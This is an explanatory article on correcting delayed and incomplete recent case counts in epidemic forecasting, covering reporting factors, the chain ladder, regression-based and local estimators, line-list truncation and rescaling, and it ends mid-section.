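# Correcting incomplete recent case counts in epidemic forecasting: rescaling, joint modelling and backcast imputation

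## Why are the newest case counts too low, and what is a reporting factor?

Epidemic forecasts estimate how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths a disease will cause over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use them to plan hospital capacity and decide when to intervene. The forecasts are usually based on a time series of daily or weekly counts. The newest counts matter most, because the number of people who catch an infection this week depends on how many had it a week or two ago, but they are also the least complete. Reports of illness take days, weeks or sometimes months to reach the agency that publishes the counts, so last week's count includes only the cases reported so far. The agency revises the count as more reports arrive, a process epidemiologists call backfill.

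Fitting a model to the raw series builds this shortfall into the forecast. The usual correction assumes that reporting delays are fairly regular. If a first report generally contains half of the cases that will eventually be reported, doubling it gives a fair estimate of the total. The multiplier, here 2, is the reporting factor. It is difficult to find the right factor for each week and to account for the uncertainty about it in the forecast.

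### From illness to published count

McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, trace the delay to several stages. Symptoms take time to appear after infection, people wait before they see a doctor, and the doctor needs time to diagnose and report the case. Awareness of an outbreak also changes how readily people seek care and doctors report cases. Reports then pass through an administrative chain, where each step can add days. In the United States, laboratories and health care systems report to local health departments, which report to the states, which report to the national level (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022, *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*).

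Germany had a similar reporting chain in 2011, when a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli* made almost 4,000 people ill. Hospitals notified the local health department, which reported through the state health department to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, note that on 23 May local and state offices received a request to pass on suspected severe cases directly, without the usual quality checks. The delay can therefore change during an outbreak when an office changes its procedure. According to Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, reporting speed also depends on how easy the disease is to diagnose, whether reports travel electronically and how many cases the offices are handling.

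Recent counts also depend on whether an agency files each case under the day the report arrived or the day the patient fell ill. Counts by arrival date are complete at once, but they group together people who fell ill at quite different times. Counts by illness date follow the epidemic itself, but they are too low for recent days because some people who have just fallen ill have not yet taken a test. Statisticians call this right-truncation because the data stop at the present and omit recent cases that will be reported later. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which the problem is severe. Laboratories often submit the genetic sequence of a coronavirus sample weeks after collecting the sample, so the organisers ask forecasters to estimate 31 past days as well as 10 future ones.

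### A seven-week example

The table below shows case counts for an invented disease. Each week the agency publishes a first count for the newest week and an updated total for each earlier week. Lag is the number of weeks since a week's count first appeared, so lag 0 is the first report.

| Week | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 71 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
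| 2 | 50 | 83 | 108 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 55 | 99 | 127 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 65 | 111 | 142 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 72 | 126 | 162 | | 162 |
| 6 | 80 | 140 | | | 140 |
| 7 | 84 | | | | 84 |

The agency first published 38 cases for week 1, then revised the count to 71, 91 and finally 100. The right-hand column shows the series that a forecaster downloads at the end of week 7. Its last four entries are 160, 162, 140 and 84, which look like an epidemic that peaked in week 5, with weekly cases then falling by almost half in two weeks.

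The decline comes from comparing counts of different ages. The 160 for week 4 has had three weeks to gain late reports, and the 84 for week 7 has had none. Counts of the same age rise every week. First reports climb from 38 to 84, and counts at lag 1 climb from 71 to 140. This is good evidence that the epidemic is still growing, but not proof, because first reports could also rise if laboratories had begun to work faster.

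The same false decline appears before week 7. A data vintage is a dataset exactly as it stood on a given past date, and the table's diagonals contain the earlier vintages. At the end of week 4, the published series was 100, 108, 99, 65. A week later, it was 100, 120, 127, 111, 72. In both, cases appear to fall at the end, yet the final counts for weeks 1 to 4 rose by 20 cases every week.

Several agencies now correct for incomplete recent counts, including the Massachusetts Department of Public Health and the Dutch public health institute on their public dashboards. But surveillance programmes mostly show the uncorrected data or cut off the incomplete weeks, according to Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Cutting off those weeks removes the misleading drop, but also the only information about what has happened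 most recently.

### The vocabulary of reporting delay

The definitions that follow are those of Beesley and colleagues, with some of the subscripts left off. Write d for the lag and N(d) for the count that the agency has published by lag d. The final count, N(∞), is the number of cases for a period once revisions have stopped; many papers call it the validation count. The reported share, π(d), is the expected fraction of the final count that has arrived by lag d:

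π(d) = E[ N(d) / N(∞) ]

E is the expected value, or the average over many periods. The reporting factor is 1/π(d), and multiplying a count at lag d by it gives an estimate of the final count.

In week 1 of the example, the fractions were 0.38, 0.71, 0.91 and 1, which correspond to factors of 2.63, 1.41, 1.10 and 1. The factor shrinks towards 1 as the count fills up. The fractions differ a little in other weeks. At lag 0, the agency had 42% of the final count for week 2, 39% for week 3 and 41% for week 4. The reported share is the expected value of these fractions. A forecaster has to estimate it from past weeks because nobody can compute the fraction for week 7 until its final count is in. Beesley and colleagues add subscripts for the week and the season to the share because reporting may be faster in some weeks or years than in others.

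The maximum delay, τ, is the lag after which a forecaster treats counts as final. In the example, the last reports arrive at lag 3, so τ = 3 and the count at that lag is final. In real data, reports seldom stop so clearly, so the forecaster has to choose τ. Höhle and an der Heiden give two common reasons for a cut-off. The data may be too thin to estimate longer delays reliably, and cases reported very late are too old to be relevant.

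Statisticians call a table like the one above a reporting triangle. Each row is a period and each column is a lag. The six cells in the lower right corner are empty because those reports have not been made yet. Many authors, including Johnson and colleagues, fill the triangle with the new reports at each lag instead of running totals, so the row for week 1 would read 38, 33, 20, 9. The two versions contain the same information. An estimate of the final count for week 7, the current week, is called a nowcast. Estimates for weeks 5 and 6, which are over but still being revised, are called backcasts.

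### Two diseases with very different delays

Beesley and colleagues worked with two datasets that come close to the extremes. The first contains more than 53,000 laboratory-confirmed cases of dengue fever, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, in Puerto Rico between 1990 and 2009. The researchers used each patient's week of diagnosis and week of reporting to reconstruct what a weekly bulletin would have contained. The first bulletin would have included only about 5% of a week's eventual cases, and nearly all the rest arrived over the following six weeks.

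Their other dataset covers influenza-like illness in the United States from 2010 to 2019, meaning visits to a doctor for flu symptoms, whether or not a test confirmed influenza. The first report contained roughly 70–90% of the final count. The reporting factor by which a first count must be multiplied is about 20 for dengue and between 1.1 and 1.4 for flu-like illness.

McGough and colleagues studied the same two surveillance systems and found similar figures (about 4% and 82% in the first week). They explain the gap by noting that the dengue system includes collecting a specimen and testing it in a laboratory, while the flu-like illness network collects only symptoms, which clinics send in electronically.

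The small dengue share also leaves few cases to multiply. Puerto Rico averaged 48 dengue cases a week over the period, so a first report of 4% would include about two people. At least one case had arrived by the first report in only 55% of the 989 weeks that McGough and colleagues examined. The dengue share also varied more from week to week than the flu-like illness share did, which makes any single multiplier less accurate.

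Even where reporting is fast, revisions can vary widely around their average. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much each US state's newest available figure for COVID-19 hospital admissions later changed in the 2024/25 season. The figure changed by at most 1% in 20% of state-weeks and by more than 25% in 18%. A forecaster does not know how much a given state's newest figure will change, though Bracher and Funk note that holiday weeks are especially prone to revision.

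### Revisions that go down, and cases that nobody reports

Late reports raise a count, but Bracher and Funk also name reclassification as a cause of revision, in which an office revises its judgment of what a record represents. In the flu-like illness data, the agency sometimes excluded a provider's reports after receiving them. Vermont's counts for the 2017–18 season often shrank over the following weeks. The definitions still hold when a count shrinks. If a first count of 50 ends as 40, the fraction reported is 1.25 and the factor is 0.8. Some correction methods assume that counts can only grow, so they fail on data like Vermont's.

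Lauer and colleagues point out that surveillance systems typically capture only a fraction of all cases, and waiting does not bring in the rest. Suppose 500 people had the example disease in week 1 and doctors ever reported only 100 of them. Backfill raises the published count from 38 to 100 but no further. The reported share at lag 0 is 38% because its denominator is the final count of 100, not the 500 people who were ill. A reporting factor therefore corrects only for delay. Estimating the missing 400 cases requires other evidence, such as a survey of blood samples or a search of hospital files.

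Hospital records can give an idea of how many cases are never reported, even for a serious disease. *Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome case reporting university hospital* (1993) describes a review of patient records at University Hospitals of Cleveland from January 1983 to July 1990. Of 291 patients with AIDS, 24 (8%) had never been reported to a state health department. In practice, forecasters also treat a case reported after the maximum delay τ as unreported.

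### Where the problem came from

Insurers worked on the problem of delayed reports before epidemiologists did. An accident may happen months before anyone files a claim, and the insurer has to set money aside for it in the meantime. Actuaries call such claims "incurred but not yet reported", abbreviated in the title *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays I. Continuous Time*. They estimate how many claims are outstanding from how quickly earlier ones were reported. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) links disease counts to the best known of these techniques, the chain ladder, which needs no assumption about the probability distribution of the counts.

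Public health took up this problem because of AIDS. By 31 March 1987, the US Centers for Disease Control had reported 33,350 cases. Harris, in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, estimated that physicians had diagnosed 42,670 by then, so more than a fifth were missing from the official total. About 70% of reports took two months or longer, about 23% took seven months or longer, and about 5% took more than three years. The delays were also growing, so a correction based on earlier delays would have been too small.

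Lawless gave the problem a general statistical form in 1994. In the notation that Höhle and an der Heiden adapt from that work, the estimate for day t, made on day T, is

N̂(t, ∞) = N(t, T) / F̂(T − t)

N(t, T) is the number of cases from day t reported by day T, and F̂(T − t) is the estimated probability that a report arrives within T − t days. The formula divides the count by this probability, which estimates the share of day t's cases reported so far. Lawless also showed how to estimate F̂ without bias from truncated records, in which the newest cases appear only if their delays were short, because reports with longer delays have not arrived yet.

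Researchers have recently applied the same reasoning outside medicine. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) study a database of armed conflict in which the count for one week of June 2024 grew from 445 events to 870. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct records of harm from AI systems for late reports before judging whether a type of harm is spreading.

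### Three strategies, and two ways to score them

Forecasters who want to keep the newest data have three main options. Rescaling divides each recent count by the share of cases reported so far and gives the result to the forecasting model as though it were data. A joint model estimates the course of the epidemic and the reporting delay together, directly from the incomplete counts. Backcast imputation draws many plausible final counts for the recent weeks, makes a forecast from each draw and pools the forecasts. Forecasters can instead use exclusion, which leaves the least complete weeks out of the model.

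To compare them, forecasters need a measure that takes account of stated uncertainty as well as the central guess. The usual one is the weighted interval score, or WIS, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for COVID-19 forecasts. It applies to forecasts that consist of a median m and several intervals, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is

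IS = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0)

The opening term charges for width. The other two charge for a miss, in proportion to its distance, and more heavily when the forecaster claimed greater certainty. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median:

WIS = [ ½ · |y − m| + Σ (α/2) · IS ] / (K + ½)

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better, and the score is measured in cases. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the WIS equals the absolute error.

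Suppose the final count for week 7 of the example disease is 200. One forecaster corrects for delay and gives a median of 190 with an 80% interval from 160 to 220. The interval contains 200, so the interval score is just its width, 60, and the WIS is (5 + 6) / 1.5, or about 7. Another forecaster uses the published count of 84 as the median, with an 80% interval from 75 to 95. That interval is a third as wide, but its upper end is 105 cases too low. The penalty multiplies this miss by ten, and the WIS is 110.

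Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated interval, so a set of 95% intervals should contain the final count about 95 times in 100. Lauer and colleagues add that the intervals should be as narrow as possible while meeting that target, since a forecaster can always reach full coverage by making them uselessly wide. Coverage well below the target means that the forecaster claimed too much certainty. Delay correction can lead to this error because the dataset may not distinguish estimated final counts from observed ones, and a model that treats the estimates as exact will tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

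## How is the reported share estimated from past reports?

The reported share has to be estimated from earlier weeks. Estimators differ in which of those weeks they can use and how much they allow reporting to change over time. A more flexible estimator can follow real changes in reporting, but each of its estimates is based on fewer cases.

### The pooled ratio

The simplest estimator takes all completed weeks, adds up their counts as they stood at lag d and divides by the sum of their final counts:

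π̂(d) = Σ N_t(d) / Σ N_t(∞)

The hat marks an estimate, and N_t(d) is the count for week t at lag d. In the example disease, weeks 1 to 4 are complete and their final counts total 520. Their counts total 208 at lag 0, 364 at lag 1 and 468 at lag 2, so the estimated shares are 208/520 = 0.4, 364/520 = 0.7 and 468/520 = 0.9. Dividing the 84 cases first reported for week 7 by 0.4 gives a nowcast of 210. The backcasts for weeks 5 and 6 are 180 and 200, so the corrected series does not show the decline seen in the published series.

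A forecaster could also compute the fraction for each week and average the fractions. In the example this gives 0.399, almost the same as the pooled ratio. But if the records also contained a quiet week with five final cases, four of them in the first report, the average would give that week's fraction of 0.8 as much weight as the fraction for a week with 160 cases. The estimated share would rise to 0.48, and the nowcast for week 7 would fall to 175. The pooled ratio would rise only to 0.404, for a nowcast of 208. Beesley and colleagues found in simulations that averaging tended to produce unstable estimates.

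The fraction of cases reported by lag d is noisier in weeks with few cases. If each case independently has the same chance π of arriving by lag d, the variance of a week's fraction is π(1 − π)/N, where N is the week's final count. With π = 0.4, the fraction typically differs from π by about 0.22 in a week with five cases and about 0.04 in a week with 140. Pooling weights each week by its final count, so the noisy weeks have little influence.

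The pooled ratio assumes that the share depends only on the lag. It also leaves out the newest τ weeks because their counts are still incomplete. For Puerto Rico's dengue reports, this excludes six weeks of data. For AIDS in the 1980s, completed data would have described the reporting system as it was more than three years earlier.

### The chain ladder

Weeks 5 and 6 of the example are unfinished, but they already show how much a count grows between lag 0 and lag 1. The chain ladder, the insurers' technique, uses this information by estimating the growth from each lag to the next:

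g(d) = Σ N_t(d) / Σ N_t(d − 1)

Both sums run over every week that has reached lag d. Weeks 1 to 6 have reached lag 1, so the first growth ratio is 630/360 = 1.75. Weeks 1 to 5 give 630/490 = 1.286 for the next step, and weeks 1 to 4 give 520/468 = 1.111 for the last. The reporting factor at lag 0 is the product of all three:

1.75 × 1.286 × 1.111 = 2.5

This factor equals 1/0.4. A count at lag 1 has two steps left, so its factor is 1.286 × 1.111 = 1.43.

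The two methods agree here because cases of the invented disease are reported very regularly. On real data they would differ slightly, entirely because of the unfinished weeks. If the chain ladder uses only completed weeks, the intermediate sums cancel, (364/208) × (468/364) × (520/468) = 520/208, leaving the pooled ratio.

According to *Negative binomial models for development triangles of counts* (Nieto-Barajas and Targino, 2026), nobody has established who invented the chain ladder or when. Johnson and colleagues built a version for disease data into the R package baselinenowcast. The package uses the number of new reports at each lag, which must be zero or more. When an agency has revised a count downwards, the package spreads the resulting negative entry over neighbouring cells before estimating anything.

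Johnson and colleagues also tested whether including the unfinished rows improves nowcasts. They made daily nowcasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany from November 2021 to April 2022, with a maximum delay of 40 days. Using only completed rows to estimate the delays raised the weighted interval score, for which lower is better, by 4% overall. The score rose by 24% for people aged 35 to 59 but fell by 10% for children under five.

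Like the pooled ratio, the chain ladder weights each week by its number of cases. The actuary Mack justified this by assuming that a growth ratio varies less when it starts from a larger count. A single large week with unusual reporting can still distort the result. *A Multiplicative Loss Function for Chain Ladder* (Grove and Marais, 2026) kept the weights but replaced the ordinary average with a geometric one, which reduces the influence of unusually large ratios. On payments in 362 American insurance datasets, this cut the typical error in projected totals from 24% to 21%, and the average over-prediction from 3.4% to 0.8%. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from datasets that both versions predicted badly, so the choice matters little for other datasets.

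The chain ladder assumes that the growth ratios from earlier weeks also apply to the newest ones. Like every estimator that relies on past reports, it therefore can't detect a change in reporting speed right away. If laboratories sped up in week 7 and the 84 cases were really half of the final count, the right nowcast would be 168, but the chain ladder would still give 210. The change would first show up a week later, when the count for week 7 grew by a factor of less than 1.75.

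### The same answer from a Poisson regression

A standard statistical model gives exactly the same estimates as the chain ladder. The model describes the new reports n_t(d) that arrive for week t at lag d. It treats them as independent Poisson variables, the usual distribution for counts of separate events, with

log E[n_t(d)] = α_t + β_d

Each row of the reporting triangle has an effect α_t, and each column has an effect β_d. If the forecaster scales the column effects so that exp(β_d) sums to 1 across lags, then exp(β_d) is the fraction of cases that arrive at exactly lag d, and exp(α_t) is the expected final count for week t.

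The forecaster fits the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the effects that make the observed cells most probable. For this model, the best fit is the one whose totals match the observed totals in every row and column. In the example, the column fractions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the final counts for weeks 5 to 7 are 180, 200 and 210. The seven final counts add up to 1,110, and 40% of that is 444, which equals the sum of the seven first reports. *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting* (2023) credits the result to Renshaw and Verrall.

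The regression makes the chain ladder's assumptions explicit. All weeks share the same column effects, so the model cannot represent a change in reporting speed. The row effects are unrelated to each other, so the estimate for week 7 depends on that week's 84 cases and the delay pattern, not on the steady rise over the previous six weeks. Some Bayesian models link neighbouring weeks and estimate the delays at the same time.

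Report counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, because its variance equals its mean. The common remedy is a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/κ, where a smaller κ means more variation. The estimates then match those of the chain ladder only approximately. Van Oirbeek (2026), in *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder*, fitted both to a standard set of insurance payments and found totals that differed by 3.2%. In simulations, a disturbance affecting all reports that arrived in the same year lowered the coverage of 95% intervals to 92%. In disease data, a holiday closure or the clearing of a backlog has the equivalent effect, changing a whole diagonal of the reporting triangle.

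### Regression on season, week and covariates

Reporting often changes in ways that a forecaster can describe. In the US flu-like illness data, first reports were more complete in recent seasons than in earlier ones, so a share pooled over all the seasons would be too low for the latest and the correction too large. Beesley and colleagues let the share vary by regressing the final counts on whatever might explain it:

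log E[N_t(∞)] = log N_t(d) + a_d + b_s + h(t) + c·X

Here a_d is the effect of the lag, b_s is the effect of season s, and h(t) is a smooth curve over the weeks of a season. X contains covariates, such as the number of patients tested or the volume of web searches about the disease. The model includes the reported count as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The other terms therefore describe only the gap between the reported and final counts, and the exponential of their sum is the reporting factor.

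With the lag effect alone, a Poisson fit gives exp(a_0) = 520/208 = 2.5, which equals the pooled ratio. Each further term lets the factor move away from that average but adds some noise. When Beesley and colleagues simulated reporting that never changed, the regression had slightly larger errors than the pooled ratio. On the real dengue and flu-like illness data, they found little evidence that the regression improved forecasts.

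The regression can also be fitted only to weeks with final counts. Early in a season, that season has none, so the forecaster has to assume that the trend from earlier years continues. The offset is a logarithm, so it is undefined for weeks whose first report contained no cases. These make up nearly half of the weeks for dengue in Puerto Rico, and dropping them would leave out the lowest fractions and so bias the estimated share upwards.

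A cruder way to let the share vary is to split the data and estimate each part separately. In the German hospital data, the average delay was 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. When Johnson and colleagues applied delay and uncertainty estimates from all ages combined to each age group, the score worsened by 14% overall. It more than doubled for the under-fives, whose cases are reported faster than average, so the combined estimates inflated their counts too much. Estimating each day of the week separately improved the German nowcasts by 7%.

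The same weekday split made nowcasts of norovirus in England worse. With 11 past observations for each weekday, the score was 51% higher than without the split, and with up to 56 it was still 26% higher. Eleven observations are few for estimating a whole delay pattern. Collecting 56 observations of a single weekday takes more than a year, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that reporting changed over that period.

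### The local estimator

When an agency changes its procedures, past seasons become a poor guide. Beesley and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that uses only the last K weeks. Few of those weeks have final counts, so the newest available counts take their place in the denominator. For a forecast made in week t:

π̂(d) = Σ N_i(d) / Σ N_i(t − i)

The sums run over weeks i from t − K to t − d − 1, and N_i(t − i) is the newest count for week i. In week 7 of the example, with K = 3, the estimate for lag 0 uses weeks 4, 5 and 6. Their first reports add up to 65 + 72 + 80 = 217 and their newest counts to 160 + 162 + 140 = 462, so the estimated share is 217/462 = 0.47. The nowcast for week 7 is 179, compared with 210 from the pooled ratio.

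The gap arises because the denominator includes counts for weeks 5 and 6, which are still incomplete. They will probably reach about 180 and 200, which would make the denominator 540 and the share 0.40. When counts are still rising, the denominator is too small and the estimated share is too high. When an agency steadily revises its counts downwards, the denominator is too large and the share, which should be above 1, is too low. In both cases the estimate is biased towards 1, so the forecaster corrects too little.

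This can change the apparent course of the epidemic. The local estimates for weeks 5, 6 and 7 are 183, 190 and 179, which suggest that the epidemic has levelled off, while the pooled estimates of 180, 200 and 210 are still rising. A longer window reduces the bias because more of its weeks are complete. With K = 6, the share at lag 0 is 0.44 and the nowcast is 192. But a longer window also includes more of the older reporting patterns that the estimator is meant to avoid.

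A chain ladder limited to the same recent weeks avoids the bias. Weeks 4 to 6 give a first growth ratio of 377/217 = 1.737, weeks 4 and 5 give a second of 304/237 = 1.283, and week 4 alone gives the last, 160/142 = 1.127. The product of the three ratios is 2.51, which gives a nowcast of 211. This calculation uses the same counts as the local estimator, plus the intermediate counts for those weeks. Each ratio compares counts for the same weeks at consecutive lags, so the calculation never treats an incomplete week as complete.

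The chain ladder needs stable delays to do this, because it applies the late growth of week 4 to week 7. It is also more fragile, since its final ratio comes from one week and any irregularity in that week's late reports would affect the nowcasts for all the others. Beesley and colleagues did not test a chain ladder with so short a window. But on both the dengue and the flu-like illness data, their local estimator gave less biased forecasts than the pooled ratio or the regression despite its built-in error, so a correction that is somewhat too small can be better than one based on outdated reporting.

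### Delays from individual records

Some agencies keep a line list, a table with one row per patient that includes the date of illness or diagnosis and the date of the report. A forecaster can estimate the delay distribution directly from these dates. The probability F(d) that a report arrives within d days is the reported share at lag d. With individual records, the forecaster can estimate delays to the day and let them depend on the patient's age or region.

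Tabulating the delays of everyone on the line list gives delays that are too short, because the list is right-truncated. At the end of week 7, it includes a patient from that week only if the report arrived without delay. For the example disease, the list would then have 906 rows. Of these patients, 444 (49%) would have no delay, and the average delay would be 0.78 weeks. The chain ladder gives 40% and an average of one week.

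Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, distinguish right-truncation from right-censoring. With right-censoring, a researcher knows that a patient exists and is still waiting for the event, so the delay must exceed a certain length. With right-truncation, the patient is absent from the data altogether. The distortion is worst while an epidemic is growing, because recent patients, who can appear only with short delays, then make up a large part of the list.

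The standard correction compares each delay only with the delays that could have been observed. For a patient who fell ill on day t and whose record is on the list on day T, the probability of a delay of d becomes

f(d) / F(T − t)

where f(d) is the probability of a delay of exactly d. In the example, 30% of reports arrive at lag 1. Among patients from week 6, only lags 0 and 1 are visible so far, and these account for 70% of all reports, so the correct probability for a visible lag of 1 is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

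Another solution works backwards from the longest delay. Among weeks that have reached lag 3, 52 of 520 reports arrived at lag 3, so F(2) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Among weeks that have reached lag 2, 140 of the 630 reports so far arrived at lag 2, so F(1) = 0.9 × (1 − 140/630) = 0.7. The same step for lag 1, where the fraction is 270 of 630, gives F(0) = 0.7 × (1 − 270/630) = 0.4. These are the chain ladder's shares, since each factor is one divided by a growth ratio. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) formally presents the chain ladder's growth ratios as estimates from truncated individual records with time reversed. With one delay pattern and weekly data, a line list therefore adds no information beyond the reporting triangle.

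It does help when the forecaster wants to fit a smooth curve to daily delays or let delays differ between patients. Charniga and colleagues advise fitting several distributions, commonly the gamma, lognormal and Weibull, and comparing them. They warn that adjusting for both truncation and epidemic growth over-corrects, making delays seem too long. Their recommended method estimated the delay poorly in simulations with both very fast growth and long delays.

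No correction can recover delays longer than the observation period. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) notes that the chain ladder does not extrapolate beyond the range of the data. Early in an outbreak, the method therefore treats the longest delay seen so far as the maximum. A fitted curve extends further, but its tail depends on the shape the forecaster chose.

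Dates of first symptoms are also often missing. In Madrid in March 2020, 53% of the 32,723 COVID-19 cases reported by the time of an early analysis had none. De Salazar, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data*, filled in the missing dates using random draws from the delays of patients reported at about the same time. These are backward delays, measured from the report back to the start of illness, but estimating the reported share requires forward delays, measured from the start of illness to the report. The two differ whenever case numbers are changing. In a growing epidemic, the patients reported today are mostly people who fell ill recently, so backward delays are shorter than forward delays, and using them to estimate the reported share would make the correction too small.

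### How far back to look

A long window makes the estimated share more stable, while a short one lets it follow changes in reporting. Stability is a bigger concern when there are few cases. Dengue in Puerto Rico averages 48 cases a week, so four weeks of data would leave a standard error of about 0.016 on a share of 0.05, and the estimated reporting factor could easily be 15 or 29 instead of 20. A full year would cut the standard error to about 0.004. Both standard errors assume that cases arrive independently, and real reporting is more erratic. For a system that counts many thousands of visits a week, this random variation is negligible, so a short window is much less of a problem.

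The chain ladder needs at least τ + 1 weeks of data, or four in the example, so that at least one week has reached the maximum delay. *Nowcast-It*, a 2025 toolbox for adjusting case counts, gives typical delays of days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, so no fixed number of weeks can suit every disease. By default, baselinenowcast takes three times the maximum delay and uses half of that period to estimate the shares and the other half to measure past errors.

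Johnson and colleagues varied this default on the German hospital data, where it came to 120 days. Doubling the period improved the score by 6%, and halving it worsened the score by 8%. Part of the difference may come from better estimates of uncertainty, because both halves of the period changed length together. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 98% with the long period and 90% with the short one. The gains from the longer period were largest for the under-fives, who had the fewest cases. On dates when the longer period improved the score, the shorter one tended to worsen it, and vice versa, so no single length was best all season.

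Beesley and colleagues tried window lengths (K) of 2 to 100 weeks for their local estimator, and forecasts were generally best when K was close to the maximum delay. Longer windows were especially harmful to forecasts in Vermont, where reporting had changed sharply between seasons.

A forecaster can also choose the length of the window based on the number of recent cases. De Salazar and colleagues pooled three days of records to estimate backward delays for Madrid and the smaller region of Murcia. If those days held fewer than 30 patients with known dates, they widened the window to seven days, and then to ten if needed. If ten days still held too few patients, they used the average delay instead of estimating a distribution.

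## How does rescaling work, and where does it break down?

Rescaling divides each recent count by the estimated share of cases reported so far:

N̂_t(∞) = N_t(d) / π̂(d)

The forecaster then fits the forecasting model to the rescaled counts instead of the published ones. For the example disease, the published counts of 162, 140 and 84 for weeks 5 to 7 become 180, 200 and 210, so the apparent fall becomes a rise.

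Rescaling changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose the forecaster assumes that cases will keep changing at last week's rate. The published count fell from 140 to 84, a ratio of 0.6, which gives a forecast of about 50 cases for week 8. The rescaled count rose from 200 to 210, a ratio of 1.05, which gives a forecast of about 220.

Rescaling's main advantage is that it works with any forecasting model, because its output is an ordinary series of counts. Beesley and colleagues point out that the alternative, including log π(d) in the model as a mean offset, requires a model for the logarithm of the expected count. Compartmental models, which calculate the flows of people between groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, don't have that form, but a forecaster can still fit them to rescaled counts.

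Rescaling is also easy to explain to forecast users. If 40% of cases have usually been reported by this point, forecasters multiply the current count by 2.5. Johnson and colleagues, whose software starts with the same calculation, report that their co-authors in public health agencies had the software running within a few days without help. Giorgio Guzzetta, who reviewed the paper, called this evidence anecdotal.

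### Small counts

When the reported share is 0.05, as for dengue in Puerto Rico, rescaling counts each reported case as 20. The estimate may therefore change by 20 cases depending on whether a clinic sent in a single report on Friday or Monday.

If cases arrive independently of one another, the typical error of a rescaled count is

√( N(1 − π) / π )

where N is the final count. For week 7 of the example, with a final count of about 210 and a share of 0.4, the error is about 18 cases, or 8%. For an average dengue week, with 48 cases and a share of 0.05, it is about 30 cases, or 63%. Four weeks with 48 cases each could easily come out as 20, 80, 0 and 60. For flu-like illness, this kind of error is well under 1%.

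In Beesley and colleagues' dengue forecasts, rescaling sometimes produced very large errors, especially with a flexible Bayesian forecasting model called Inferno. They traced these errors to the combination of a low reported share and few cases. Yet rescaling was among the methods that most often gave the best one-week dengue forecast, so its weakness there seems to be occasional extreme values rather than consistently poor results.

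Multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so nearly half of the time a forecaster who rescaled the first dengue report would estimate no dengue cases in the newest week. A model that takes the logarithm of cases can't use a zero.

baselinenowcast, the R package by Johnson and colleagues, avoids this with a small change to the formula:

N̂_t(∞) = ( N_t(d) + 1 − π(d) ) / π(d)

The change comes from a Bayesian argument, which assumes that every final count is equally likely before any reports arrive and that each case has a chance π of having been reported. Given y reports, the expected number of cases still missing is (y + 1)(1 − π)/π, and adding the y reported cases gives the formula above. When π is 0.05, the formula turns zero reports into 19 cases, one into 39 and two into 59. When π is 0.4, it turns 84 reports into 211.5 cases, where plain division gives 210.

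The adjustment adds the same amount, (1 − π)/π, to every count. That amount is negligible when π is 0.4 but reaches 19 cases when π is 0.05, which can be far too many in a quiet season. If five people fell ill each week, plain rescaling would give estimates ranging from 0 to 20 or more but averaging 5, while the adjusted estimates would average 24. The adjustment assumes that every final count is equally likely, which makes little sense for a disease that has been rare for months. Knowing the case levels of recent weeks would help, but neither formula uses them.

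### Estimates that look like data

After rescaling, the forecasting model gives the estimated 210 for week 7 the same weight as the final 160 for week 4.

In weeks 1 to 4 of the example, the first report contained between 38% and 42% of the final count. The 84 cases first reported for week 7 therefore imply a final count of 221 at 38%, or 200 at 42%. This means cases may have grown by 10% in the last week or not at all. If that growth rate continues for four more weeks, the weekly count will be about 330 in the first case and 200 in the second. A forecaster who enters 210 gets a single forecast that rises to about 255, with an interval that includes only the model's usual week-to-week noise.

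Rescaling fills gaps in the data with expected values, and statisticians have long known that this makes intervals too narrow. In the dengue forecasts by Beesley and colleagues, 95% intervals built on rescaled data covered only about 65% of outcomes. Imputation, which fills the gaps with random draws, raised coverage to nearly 90%.

The effect isn't always this large. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) describes a method for estimating the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each case infects. The method estimates daily infections from case counts and then treats those estimates as exact, which in principle makes its intervals too narrow, but its coverage was still competitive in tests. However, it doesn't correct the case counts for late reports, and how uncertainty in a nowcast would affect the estimated reproduction number remains an open question. How much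 it matters to treat estimates as exact probably depends on how rough they are, and first reports of dengue are among the roughest surveillance data.

### Dividing by an uncertain share

Dividing by the expected share underestimates the expected final count when the share is uncertain. Suppose the true share for week 7 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Dividing by the average share gives 84/0.4 = 210, but the two possible final counts are 280 and 168, which average 224. A share 0.1 below average raises the final count by more than a share 0.1 above average lowers it.

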